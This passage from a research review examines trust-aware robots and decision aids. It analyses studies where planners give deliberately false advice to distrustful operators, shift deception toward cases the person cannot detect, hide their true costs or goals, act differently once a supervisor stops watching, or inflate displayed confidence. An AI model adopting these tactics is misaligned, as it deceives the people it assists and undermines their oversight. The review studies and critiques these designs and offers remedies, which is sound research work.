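which is negative whenever trust is below one half. Under the disuse model, an operator who ignores the robot makes the same choice whatever it recommends, so only the times when the operator follows the advice matter. The advantage of honest advice is then TΔ, which is never negative.

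Suppose the robot finds a 6% chance of a threat. Going without gear loses 12.2 points on average and wearing it loses 50.7, so the difference, Δ, is 38.4. If trust is 1/3 and the operator does the opposite of advice they distrust, honest advice to go without gear loses 37.9 points on average, while false advice to wear it loses 25.1, so false advice is better by 12.8 points. If the operator instead falls back on their own judgment when they distrust the advice, honest advice is better by 12.8 points.

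### When low trust becomes useful

Planning ahead gives the robot even more incentive to give false advice under the reverse psychology model. The robot has the most influence over an operator whose trust is close to 0 or 1, because that operator's response is easy to predict. An operator with trust of 0.1 makes the better choice 90% of the time if the robot always recommends the worse one. An operator with trust of 0.5 is equally likely to make either choice, whatever the robot recommends.

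False advice is also usually wrong, so it lowers trust further and makes the next piece of false advice more effective. Guo and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which the robot tries to move trust further in whichever direction it already leans. When trust is at the midpoint, the robot tries to lower it, because failures weigh more than successes. If α and β are both 75, a correct recommendation moves trust from 0.50 to 0.53, while a wrong one moves it to 0.44, almost twice as far. The planner therefore gives false advice even to some operators whose trust is slightly above one half, except at the last site, where it has no later sites to plan for.

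Under the disuse model, this loop disappears. An honest recommendation helps immediately, and because it is usually correct, it also raises trust, which makes the operator more likely to follow the next one. Guo and colleagues also tried making the briefing more accurate than the robot's scan. The planner then assigned a higher value to low trust than to high trust, since the operator would do better alone. In that case, low trust is both calibrated and better for team reward.

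Guo and colleagues warn that manipulation could do long-term damage, such as leading the operator to stop using the robot. Their reverse psychology model can't produce that outcome, because the operator always reacts to the advice. Within the model, a longer mission favors false advice, so the case against manipulation has to rest on something other than the score. A robot that always recommended the worse choice would be right about 25% of the time, and trust would sink toward 2.5/(2.5 + 15), or 0.14. The operator would then make the better choice 86% of the time, compared with 60% for an operator whose trust in an honest robot had settled at 0.6.

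### The price of a bonus for gaining trust

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to give the robot a bonus whenever it gains trust, which in this task means whenever its recommendation turns out to be correct. The reward at site k becomes

R(k) + λ(k) if trust rises, and R(k) if it doesn't,

where R is the mission reward and λ(k) = 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)). The bonus is worth 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.5 at the tenth. Guo and colleagues made it shrink so that the robot would build trust early and concentrate on the mission later.

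They ran each combination of robot and operator 10,000 times. These are the average results with an accurate robot and an operator whose trust starts at 0.33:

| What the robot maximizes | What it assumes distrustful operators do | Mission reward if they do the opposite | Mission reward if they use their own judgment | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission reward | The opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
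| Mission reward and trust bonus | The opposite | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Mission reward | Use their own judgment | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

When the operator really does the opposite of what the robot advises, the bonus lowers the mission reward from −768 to −833, about 8% more losses, and raises final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. If trust starts at 0.67, most operators would receive honest advice even without the bonus, and adding it changes little. The mission reward goes from −798 to −801, and final trust from 0.60 to 0.63. Each average reward has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 3-point difference could be chance.

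Even with the bonus, the robot still gives false advice to an operator who starts out distrustful. Each correct or wrong recommendation changes trust by a known amount, so the final trust shows roughly how often the robot was right. With mission reward alone, it was right at about 4 of the 15 sites, close to what constant false advice would produce. Adding the bonus raised this to about 8. The robot in the last row, which had no reason to give false advice, was right at about 11.

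The shrinking bonus helps explain this partial result. At the first site, with a 6% chance of a threat, honest advice is 88 percentage points more likely than false advice to earn the 30-point bonus. That advantage is worth about 27 points, more than the 12.8 that honest advice loses. But if the robot has been right three times and wrong once by the fifth site, trust is 0.40. Honest advice at a similar site then loses 7.7 points, and the bonus offsets only 5.3. The robot would go back to false advice if it considered only the current site. An early mistake like this is common because an honest robot is wrong a quarter of the time.

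All three mission rewards are also much lower than the team could achieve with honest advice that the operator believed. An operator who followed an accurate and honest robot at every site would lose about 676 points on average. False advice recovers part of what the team loses through distrust, but it leaves the operator unable to use the robot's information properly. In the simulation, an operator with trust of 0.22 still follows 22% of the recommendations, so at a dangerous site the operator may enter without gear on the advice of a robot that has detected the threat.

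### Rewarding trust and rewarding accurate trust

In this simulation, rewarding every increase in trust does little harm because only correct advice can raise trust, so the bonus in effect rewards correct advice. If sending a reassuring message or hiding a failure also raised trust, the bonus would reward those too.

A bonus for calibrated trust would have the same problem as the dropped bottles, because a robot can close the gap between trust and performance by performing worse. The robot that gave the most false advice had the smallest gap between the operator's trust and how often its recommendations were right. They were right about 27% of the time and trust was 0.22, a gap of 0.05. The honest robot's recommendations were right about 75% of the time and trust was 0.48, a gap of 0.27.

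The operator needs to know how often the robot would be right if it were honest. The gap between trust and that rate is 0.53 for the robot that usually gave false advice, 0.40 for the one with the bonus and 0.27 for the honest one, which reverses the order.

In their 2023 paper on reward shaping, Guo and colleagues limit how much mission reward a robot will give up to earn a trust bonus. They assign a value Φ to every level of trust and give the robot a bonus of γΦ(next) − Φ(current) at each step, where γ is the discount factor. When the bonuses are discounted and summed over N steps, the intermediate values cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(final) − Φ(initial). For a given starting level of trust, the total bonus therefore depends only on the final level. If the robot could gain at most ε points by ending at a different level of trust, it will never give up more than ε points of discounted mission reward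 to get there.

The test used the same kind of threat search, again with a simulated operator who does the opposite of what the robot advises when distrustful. At a site with a 6% chance of a threat, the robot with ε = 0 reversed its advice once trust fell below about one half. With ε = 30 it stayed honest down to somewhat lower levels of trust, and with ε = 300 it was honest in most cases. The method limits how much reward the robot gives up by being honest, so the robot will still give false advice when doing so gains more than that limit.

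They did not simulate their version that moves trust toward a target, but it could reward false advice even with the right target. Suppose a robot is right 75% of the time and its operator, with α = 90 and β = 10, trusts it at 0.90. A correct recommendation raises trust to 0.91, farther from the target of 0.75, while a wrong one lowers it to 90/120, or 0.75. The robot could therefore reach the target by deliberately giving one piece of false advice. A reward based on the operator's final trust needs a separate penalty for advice that contradicts the robot's own information.

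### A card game in which some false advice stays hidden

In the threat search, the team always finds out whether the robot's recommendation was right. Yu and colleagues' card game lacks this safeguard. It is a version of Cheat, in which players try to get rid of their cards by putting them face down and announcing what they are, truthfully or not. Here, an opponent discards cards, and a robot on the player's side advises the player whether to accuse the opponent of cheating. The robot knows whether the opponent cheated, but the player doesn't know that it knows.

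Only an accusation turns the cards over, so without one nobody finds out whether the robot's recommendation was right. Yu and colleagues use a trust model like Guo and colleagues', except that trust changes only after an accusation. Their simulated player weighs the robot's advice against the cards in play. When trust is low, advice to accuse makes the player less likely to accuse.

Yu and colleagues recorded 8,000 simulated games in which the robot gave random advice, then used them to train three policies with reinforcement learning. The team-reward policy earns 0.1 points for each card its player gets rid of and each card the opponent has to pick up. The global-trust policy earns the same points plus the current level of trust, between 0 and 1, at every decision. The reward for ToP-ToM, the policy they propose, depends on what the robot infers about the player's trust. The name refers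 to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe.

The paper is inconsistent about when ToP-ToM's trust term applies. The term is multiplied by ⌈0.5 − T⌉, which is 1 when trust (T) is below one half and 0 when it is above. But according to a sentence after the formula, trust counts only above one half. The results section matches the formula, and so do the results themselves, since ToP-ToM performs much like the team-reward policy when trust is high and very differently when it is low.

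Accuracy here is the share of decisions in which the player correctly judged whether the opponent was cheating:

| Policy | Trust below 0.5 | Trust above 0.5 | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random advice | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Team reward | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Global trust | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| ToP-ToM | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

With the team-reward policy, players did about equally well at low and high trust, because those who distrusted the robot tended to do the opposite of its false advice. When trust was low, ToP-ToM did worse than random advice, probably because it gave more honest advice to players who tended to do the opposite. This isn't necessarily a fault, but it leaves ToP-ToM only 2 percentage points more accurate overall than random advice, even though the robot always has the correct answer.

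Yu and colleagues also counted how often reverse psychology succeeded, meaning that the robot gave false advice to a distrustful player, who did the opposite and so made the right choice:

| Policy | Opponent cheated | Opponent did not cheat | Share with the cards left face down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 3,484 | 454 | 12% |
| Global trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% |
| ToP-ToM | 192 | 1,468 | 88% |

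The two columns of counts differ in whether the player could discover that the advice was false. If the opponent has cheated, the robot tells the distrustful player not to make an accusation. The player makes one anyway, which reveals the cards and shows that the advice was wrong. If the opponent has been honest, the robot tells the player to make an accusation. The player refuses, so the cards stay face down and the robot loses no trust.

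ToP-ToM cut successful tricks by 58% overall, from 3,938 to 1,660, but tricks that left no evidence more than tripled, from 454 to 1,468. The trust term penalizes the robot for losing trust, and in this game false advice loses trust only if the cards turn over. The robot therefore shifted much of its deception to cases the player would not notice. Yu and colleagues regard this as the best policy because it keeps the benefits to the team without compromising trust. However, it is worse for the player's judgment than it looks, because a player who never sees that the advice was false cannot learn how the robot behaves.

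These counts include only the tricks that worked. When the player made an accusation that the robot had falsely recommended, the cards turned over and exposed the mistake. Yu and colleagues also don't report how many chances each policy had to deceive, so readers can't convert the counts into rates of deception.

If the formula is correct, another problem with ToP-ToM's reward is that it encourages the robot to raise trust to just below one half and no further. At a trust of 0.49, the robot earns 0.49 points per decision from the trust term, about as much as for a difference of five cards. At 0.51, it earns nothing from that term. The accuracy figures are consistent with players remaining distrustful. If the overall figure is an average across all decisions, trust was below one half in about 30% of ToP-ToM's decisions, compared with roughly 11% for random advice and 13% for the global-trust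 policy.

A designer could avoid the shift toward hidden deception by penalizing all false advice, whether or not the player could discover it. When the robot makes its recommendation, it already has information on whether the opponent cheated, so the designer can apply the penalty without waiting for the cards to be turned over.

### Evidence on people who distrust advice

The robots in both studies give false advice because their designers assumed that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are told. Guo and colleagues base this assumption on a 2011 study of reverse psychology between people, by MacDonald, Nail and Harper. Gizmodo describes that study as a survey of 200 college students, about two-thirds of whom said they used reverse psychology in daily life. But the survey is about using the tactic, as the robot does in Guo and colleagues' simulation, and doesn't show how often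 the robot's targets would respond as intended.

In *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response*, the psychologists Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald (2013) use the term anticonformity for purposely doing the opposite of what someone suggests. They distinguish it from independence, in which the suggestion has no influence, much as Guo and colleagues distinguish reverse psychology from disuse. One explanation for anticonformity is reactance, in which people who feel that someone is threatening their freedom do the opposite to restore it. Disliking the other person can have the same effect. Both motives differ from thinking the advice is probably wrong, so a trust score based on a robot's successes and failures may predict them poorly.

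Anticonformity was very rare in Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people judged the lengths of lines after a group had given wrong answers. Nail and colleagues report that only one of the 984 responses that could have moved away from the majority's position did so, and that one may have been a mistake. But Asch's participants had little reason to think the group was against them, so the result doesn't show what people do with advice from a source they distrust.

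People sometimes have good reason to bet against an adviser. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014), 16 pairs of men played a betting game. The player in each pair saw a pie chart of the odds of blue and green, and the adviser, who had better information, advised him which color to choose. The adviser's bonuses gave him reason to help at some times and mislead at others, and the player knew this could happen. The players' choices best fit a model in which they tracked how accurate the advice was and how quickly the adviser's intentions were changing, then combined this with the odds on the chart.

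Someone who reasons this way decides whether to follow advice based on what they already know as well as how much they trust the adviser. Suppose an adviser who is right 30% of the time recommends blue. If the chart shows a 75% chance of blue, Bayes' rule lowers that to 56%, and the player should still choose blue. If the chart shows 55%, the same advice lowers it to 34%, and the player should do the opposite of what the adviser recommends.

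The closest evidence about robots comes from threat-search experiments that Guo and colleagues' group at the University of Michigan ran with people. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) analyzed data from 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses with a drone that advised them when to use an armored vehicle. The drone's planner used a model in which people do the opposite of what the drone recommends when they don't trust it, and included a bonus for gaining trust. The researchers sorted participants into three groups by how their trust changed, and called the group with consistently low trust disbelievers. A robot without the bonus would be most likely to give false advice to these people. But Bhat and colleagues did not test whether the disbelievers did the opposite of what the drone recommended, and suggested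 that future studies try other models of behavior.

The group then switched to a version of the disuse model. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), a study with 12 people, the probability that someone follows a recommendation is

T + (1 − T)q,

where q is the probability that they would have chosen the same action by themselves. The better that action looks to them, the higher q is. Bhat and colleagues write that this model removes the manipulation problem as long as the person and the robot have the same priorities, so they dropped the trust bonus. The change removes a robot's incentive to give false advice by changing what the robot assumes about people, so it matters whether the new assumption is more accurate.

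A larger experiment suggests that the disuse model is more accurate than the reverse psychology model. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), 54 people searched 40 sites in each of three missions, with a different version of the robot each time, and rated their trust after each site. In one condition, average trust was 0.42, so the reverse psychology model predicts that people would choose the recommended action at about 17 of the 40 sites. They chose it at 28. In each of the other five conditions, agreement was also at least six sites above that model's prediction. The disuse model can explain the 28 agreements if people who ignored the robot happened to choose the action it recommended about half the time.

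This comparison treats a rating of 42 out of 100 as a 42% chance of following the robot, and participants may not have used the scale that way. A few people may also have done the opposite of what the robot advised without this showing in the average. But results from 24 of these participants, also reported in Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, point in the same direction. They acted in much the same way with all three versions of the robot, although they agreed with one version much more often than with the others. People who reversed the advice they distrusted would have acted differently when the advice changed. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* suggests that the screen, which showed the drone's estimate of the danger and the time each option would take, usually gave people enough information to decide for themselves.

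None of these experiments was designed to give distrustful people false advice, and Yu and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The results also come from students who had information besides the advice. Someone who has only a robot's recommendation, and thinks it is usually wrong, has much more reason to do the opposite.

A designer who is unsure how distrustful operators behave can still compare the robots in the threat search. If p is the probability that the operator does the opposite of what the robot advises, the robot that exploits this loses 768p + 809(1 − p) points on average, and the honest robot, which assumes disuse, loses 878p + 711(1 − p). The honest robot does better when p is below about 47%. The robot with the trust bonus never has the best expected score. On the evidence from Michigan, a designer interested only in the score should choose the honest robot,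 at least for operators who can see the danger estimate themselves. The honest robot also finishes with the highest trust of the three.

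## A robot whose operator does not know or share its goal

The robot that dropped bottles and the robots that gave false advice misled people to earn points for the whole team. Without a shared score, a robot can gain at the operator's expense. An operator who doesn't know the robot's goal also has to infer it from the robot's actions, and the robot can choose actions that suggest a false goal.

### Bringing one plate instead of two

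In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh analyze a game in which a robot and a person set a table. Both want more plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. On each of two trips, either the robot or the person can bring one or two plates. At the end, both get a point for every plate on the table, minus a penalty for the plates they carried themselves. The penalty for bringing u plates on one trip is θᵣu² points for the robot and θₕu² for the person. The robot knows both θᵣ and θₕ, while the person knows only θₕ.

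In the main example, θᵣ is 0.2 and θₕ is 0.25. If the person knew the robot's cost, the robot would bring two plates on each trip. (The person doing all the carrying would also be a stable outcome, but Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does it when both costs are this low.)

The robot can do better by bringing only one plate on the first trip. A robot that wasn't trying to influence anyone would bring two plates if its cost θᵣ were below 1/3, where 2 − 4θᵣ is greater than 1 − θᵣ, and one plate if its cost were between 1/3 and 1. Suppose the person starts out thinking that any cost from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely. After seeing a single plate, they conclude that the cost is between 1/3 and 1, with an average estimate of 0.67, more than three times the true value. They then carry two plates themselves on the second trip.

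| | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person infers it from the single plate | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The trick gains the robot 0.4 points, loses the person 2, and leaves three plates on the table instead of four. A robot that maximized the sum of the two scores would carry everything, for a total of 6.4 instead of 4.8, so the trick is worthwhile only because this robot doesn't count the person's loss.

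The person would also do better to wait. If they carried nothing on the second trip, a robot with a true cost of 0.2 would gain most by bringing two plates, and the person would finish with 3 points.

### A person who suspects the robot

The person in this example is trusting in the sense that they assume the robot isn't choosing its actions to influence them. Losey and Sadigh also consider a person who knows that it might be. This person works out which robots would gain from bringing one plate and leaving the rest. That plan earns the robot 3 − θᵣ points, while carrying everything earns 4 − 8θᵣ, so the robot gains from the trick whenever its cost is above 1/7. When the robot brings a single plate, this person therefore infers a cost between 1/7 and 1, with an average of 0.57. That is still high enough for them to carry two plates and finish with 2 points, just like the trusting person.

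Suspicion helps only if the person also has some idea of what robots' costs usually are. In another version of the game, low costs are much more common than high ones, and the person knows this. The suspicious person estimates the cost at 0.22, and the robot can't persuade them to carry anything, so the robot brings all four plates and the person gets 4 points. A trusting person with the same knowledge estimates 0.43 and still does the carrying.

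### Influence that keeps people involved

Losey and Sadigh also ran an experiment in which 10 people balanced a simulated pendulum on a moving cart, with help from a robot. Participants had five trials with a robot that always pushed to keep the pendulum upright. The other five were with a robot that was meant to get people involved as well as keep the pendulum upright, so it pushed the pendulum the wrong way at the start to make them take over.

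People were active for significantly more of the time with the second robot, and the pendulum was upright for significantly less of it. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 with the helpful robot to 3.45 with the second. People were wrong about the second robot's goal, yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, not a significant difference).

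The false belief may not have caused the extra effort, because balancing a pendulum takes more work when the robot keeps pushing it the wrong way, whatever the person thinks of the robot's motives. The researchers also scripted those pushes instead of letting a planner choose them, so the experiment doesn't test whether a planner's model of a trusting person is accurate.

Losey and Sadigh argue that this kind of influence could be useful in rehabilitation, where patients can end up doing too little if a robot helps too much. The argument is strong because patients presumably want to recover. But the benefit would come from their effort, not from the false belief, and a robot could instead reduce its help and tell them why. The experiment didn't compare these two approaches or test whether people balanced the pendulum better on their own afterwards.

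In a simulation of this kind of influence, a robot and a person had to push a table toward a goal. The simulation penalized the robot's effort about five times as heavily as the person's, but the person started out believing that the robot's effort carried almost no penalty. The robot first pulled the table away from the goal, which persuaded the person to take over, and both ended up with lower penalties than when the robot simply pushed. The person's estimate had been far too low and the pull raised it, so the belief became more accurate, at least at first. In the plate game, a similar signal made the person's belief less accurate. The robot's reward has the same kind of formula in both cases, and nothing in it favors the accurate signal over the misleading one.

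A robot can also benefit from hiding information when it shares the person's goal. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) analyzes such teams when the person is unsure what type of robot they are working with. Withholding information can earn the team more reward if the interaction is short or the person learns slowly. In short interactions, people earned more with robots that withheld information and rated them about as highly as transparent ones.

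### People learn to expect the trick

Over longer periods, people learn to anticipate such a robot. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025), people shared simulated roads with an autonomous car that was rewarded for slowing them down and planned as if their reactions to it would never change. Over 36 encounters, 45 online participants became more likely to pass the car instead of yielding. Ten people who drove with a steering wheel and pedals also got farther along the road by the end. They had practiced until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the change.

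The researchers then looked for ways to make the influence last. In one experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed a room to fetch blocks while a drone flew across their path. The drone wanted to cross first, and its reward was

λH(φ) + Σ r,

where r is the drone's own task reward, φ is the person's belief about the drone's goal, and H(φ) is the entropy of that belief, a measure of uncertainty. If the person thinks two goals are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If they are 90% sure of one, it is 0.47 bits. The weight λ sets how much the drone gains from keeping the person unsure.

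The drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 crossings, it spent significantly less time backing up for people than a drone without the entropy term. The drivers and walkers in these experiments were not operators deciding whether to rely on a robot, but the objective is still informative because it is close to the opposite of a calibration objective. It rewards the robot when people cannot tell what its goal is.

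### Different weights for health and time

A robot can have different priorities from its operator without trying to hide them. Bhat and colleagues studied this in the threat search, where a robot recommends whether to send in an armored vehicle before entering a building. In their simulations, the person and the robot each give a weight w to avoiding injury and 1 − w to saving time. Using the vehicle always costs 10 units of time, and meeting a threat without it costs 10 units of health. If the chance of a threat is d, the vehicle is worth using when

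10wd > 10(1 − w), or d > (1 − w)/w.

A robot with w = 0.5 never recommends the vehicle, because the chance of a threat, d, would have to exceed 1. A person with w = 0.7 wants the vehicle whenever that chance is above 43%. At a building with a 60% chance of a threat, going in without the vehicle has a lower expected loss than using it under the robot's weights (3 versus 5), but a higher one under the person's (4.2 versus 3). A designer therefore can't say how reliable the robot's advice is without deciding whose weights to use.

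The simulated people judged each recommendation by how it turned out, using their own weights. For the person with w = 0.7, advice to go in without the vehicle was right whenever the building was empty. A robot that always gave this advice would be right 70% of the time in a town with threats in 30% of its buildings, but only 30% of the time in a town with threats in 70% of them. This helps explain the main result of the simulations, which is that mismatched weights reduced trust in the robot much more in dangerous towns than in safe ones.

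Matching weights did not guarantee trust. When the person and the robot were both extremely averse to risk, the robot kept recommending the vehicle, which usually turned out to be unnecessary in safer towns. The person counted each unnecessary recommendation as a mistake and had little trust in the robot, even though its advice followed from their own priorities.

In the 40-site missions described earlier, Bhat and colleagues compared three versions of the robot. The averages below come from 24 of the students. Performance here combines the health and time remaining at the end, weighted as each student had specified beforehand.

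| What the robot did | Average trust | Agreements out of 40 | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed the person had its own weights | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Learned the person's weights but kept its own | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| Learned the person's weights and adopted them | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

Trust was significantly higher with the robot that adopted the person's weights, but the differences in performance were not significant. Agreement rose mainly because the robot's advice moved closer to what the students would have done anyway. The students also felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. The advice may have been better by their own priorities, so the extra trust could be justified. But the experiment doesn't compare trust with how often the advice was right by those priorities, and a robot that learned only to agree with people could produce a similar rise in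 trust.

Another 30 students worked with robots that started from a good estimate of people's weights, based on earlier participants. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 with all three versions. People were less willing to rely on the robot that kept adapting than on the one that didn't learn, perhaps because the adapting robot was harder to predict. Starting with roughly the right weights seems to have mattered more than adjusting to each person.

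Bhat and colleagues suggest that a robot should sometimes adopt only part of a person's priorities, because those priorities may not be the best ones for the task. The robot's priorities would then still differ somewhat from the operator's, and the operator would have to know this to interpret its advice correctly. A display could, for instance, show how the robot weighs time against injury.

### Acting as expected until the supervisor stops watching

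*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that behaves differently once its supervisor trusts it. The robot and the supervisor have different ideas of the task, such as different maps of a building, so the most efficient plan may look wrong to the supervisor. The robot can follow this plan or a less efficient one that the supervisor expects. The supervisor sometimes watches and can stop the robot, but watches less as trust rises.

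The model has four levels of trust. Following the expected plan raises trust by one level. If the robot follows the cheap plan and the supervisor isn't watching, trust also rises, because the supervisor sees only that the robot finished the job. If the supervisor is watching, trust falls by one level. The expected cost of the cheap plan is

(1 − ω)C + ωS,

where ω is the probability that the supervisor watches, C is the cost of the plan, and S is the cost of a run that the supervisor stops, including a penalty for not finishing.

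From data on people, the researchers estimated that supervisors watch 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust, and 64%, 52% and 23% at successively higher levels. Suppose the cheap plan costs 10 if completed and 100 if stopped, while the expected plan costs 60. The cheap plan then costs an average of 75, 67, 57 and 31 at the four levels. The robot should therefore follow the expected plan at the two lower levels and the cheap plan at the two higher ones, even without considering later trust. The researchers' planner produced this policy under most of the settings they tried.

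They tested it with 79 students, who supervised a simulated robot for 10 rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or earn extra points by labeling images. The analysis left out anyone who watched in three rounds or fewer, so it says little about the people who were quickest to leave the robot alone. These were the results for the rest:

- With the trust-aware robot, average trust in the last round was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.55 with a robot that chose between the two plans at random, and 0.39 with one that always followed the cheap plan.
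- The combined cost of the robot's plans and the supervisor's time averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with one that always did what the supervisor expected. The growth in trust did not differ significantly between these two.

The size of the cost difference depends heavily on the costs the researchers assigned to actions. An ordinary action had a cost of 1, while clearing or crossing rubble had a cost between 4 and 245.

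### Whether the supervisor's trust stays justified

If the robot's map is correct, as the model assumes, the supervisor is right to be confident that the robot will finish the job. Participants earned 200 points for labeling images while the robot succeeded and 100 for watching it succeed, so it made sense to stop watching.

But the supervisor's confidence about how the robot will do the job would be misplaced once trust is high. The trust questionnaire asked about predictability as well as dependability, and the robot earned trust early on by following plans that the supervisor expected. Once trust was high, it stopped following them, so what the supervisor had learned about its behavior at low trust no longer applied.

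This matters if the supervisor has a good reason for expecting a particular route. For example, they may want the robot to avoid a corridor where people are working, but its most efficient route goes through it. Zahedi and colleagues' model covers this case because it allows for differences in goals as well as maps. While trust is low and the supervisor watches often, the robot stays out of the corridor. At the highest level of trust, it goes through. A supervisor who still watches 23% of the time has a 73% chance of catching it within five runs. In the model, trust then drops by one level and can recover after a single good run. A real supervisor might instead conclude that the robot's earlier good behavior doesn't predict what it does when trusted.

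Zahedi and colleagues recognize that complete trust would be dangerous if the robot's map might be wrong, so they suggest adding a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching. Suppose the cheap plan in the example above has a 5% chance of failing and an unwatched failure costs 1,000. The plan's expected cost at the highest level of trust rises from 31 to about 69, so the robot goes back to the expected plan, which costs 60. The penalty makes the robot more careful but gives the supervisor no information about the robot's map.

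The robot could also explain itself by giving the supervisor information that leads them to expect the lower-cost plan. The model allows this, although the experiment offered only the two plans without explanations. With the same numbers, an explanation with a cost below 50 would reduce the total cost from the first run. The supervisor would then know why the robot takes the lower-cost route and could object if there was a reason to avoid it.

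### What a success rate leaves out

A robot's success rate alone may not show what it can do or what it is trying to do. In the drone experiment by Xie and colleagues, a highly capable drone succeeded 66% of the time in thunderstorms, and a less capable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather. If the first always flew into storms in search of larger rewards and the second always waited for clear skies, they would have the same success rate. But in rain, the first would succeed 83% of the time and the second would never succeed.

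Some participants made this kind of mistake. Of those who worked with the less capable, cautious drone, 52.5% identified it correctly at the end and 22.5% thought it was cautious but highly capable. Xie and colleagues note that a cautious drone chooses safer options and therefore succeeds more often, which may have made it seem more capable than it was.

People who preferred risky options were more likely to delegate to a drone they saw as a risk-taker, while cautious people were less likely to. Leaving out judgments of intention made a statistical model predict these decisions much worse, by 84 points on the Akaike information criterion, compared with 39 points for leaving out judgments of capability. A model that used only overall trust was 82 points worse than the full model.

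The plate-carrying robot shows that a reliability score can completely miss a person's error about a robot's goal. The robot never drops a plate, so a person who gives it a 100% chance of delivering whatever it picks up has no gap between trust and reliability, but still loses 2 points. Xie and colleagues asked participants to predict which location the drone would choose as well as whether it would succeed there, and a similar prediction would expose the error about the plates. Asked how many plates the robot would bring on the second trip if they stayed in their chair, the misled person would say one, but the robot would bring two.

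## Decision aids that overstate their confidence to raise team accuracy

Designers of decision aids, which are software advisers, face the same choice of objective as designers of trust-aware robots. Researchers have tested this choice directly on people. An aid built for team reward should show whatever level of confidence leads the operator to the most accurate decisions.

A decision aid can improve a team's accuracy by overstating its confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) took advice with roughly accurate confidence levels and exaggerated those levels, which improved people's final answers.

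### Fitting the number to the reader

Each participant did one of four tasks: deciding which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or, from census details, how much someone earned. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants moved a pointer along a scale between the two answers, farther from the middle the surer they were. A marker then showed the AI's advice and confidence, and they could move the pointer again. More confident answers earned more when they were right and less when they were wrong, but participants didn't find out which answers were correct.

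The advice was really an average of earlier participants' answers, standing in for an AI model. The advice's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average.

The 246 people in the first round made limited use of this advice, moving their pointers only about half the time. With paintings, they were right 64% of the time alone and 76% after seeing advice that was right 90% of the time.

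Vodrahalli and colleagues used this data to train two neural networks, one to predict whether a person would move the pointer and the other to predict how far. Together the networks do the job of a trust-behavior model, but they contain no trust that rises or falls with experience. The researchers then looked for the display that would produce the best final answers from the simulated people. If c is the AI's original confidence in its recommended answer, its log-odds are L = ln(c/(1 − c)). The altered display shows the confidence whose log-odds are

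αL + β,

where α and β are two numbers, neither of them negative, that the search adjusts. With α = 1 and β = 0, nothing changes. With both equal to 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, 80% becomes 92%, and even a toss-up becomes 73%. The recommended answer always stays the same. The search settled on a large β, so the displayed confidence was high as soon as the advice favored either answer.

### What the exaggeration achieved

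For the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new Americans per task and randomly showed them advice with the original or the altered confidence. The altered confidence led to larger gains in accuracy and in people's confidence in the right answer on nearly every task. The gains were larger for paintings and photographs, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time. Groups of 50 people in the United Kingdom then repeated the painting and photograph tasks. Their final accuracy with the altered confidence was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for photographs. The improvement in accuracy across both countries was significant (p = 0.009).

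Part of the gain may have come from correcting an understatement of the advice's accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants in the first round that the advice was about 80% accurate. If they told later participants the same, the figure was 10 points too low for people judging paintings. The experiments don't show whether giving those people the right figure would have worked as well as exaggerating the advice's confidence.

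Another experiment, with 100 people judging paintings, suggests that exaggerating the AI's confidence did little to help people tell good advice from bad. Two of the four groups saw a marker at a fixed distance from the middle of the scale, either halfway to the end or 95% of the way. This marker showed which answer the AI favored but not how sure it was, so it couldn't show people which advice to reject. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original confidence, 28.5 with the altered confidence, 26.5 with the halfway marker and 29.1 with the marker near the end. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, and the unadjusted increases were 10.2, 12.8, 16.6 and 11.2 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

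Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and they don't recommend the method for practical use. They describe the altered confidence as a nudge for people who don't fully absorb what a figure like 70% means.

### Explanations chosen for their effect

Designers can alter explanations in the same way. Many decision aids use methods such as LIME and SHAP to score how much each piece of information counted toward the recommendation. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, kept an AI's recommendations unchanged but replaced the scores.

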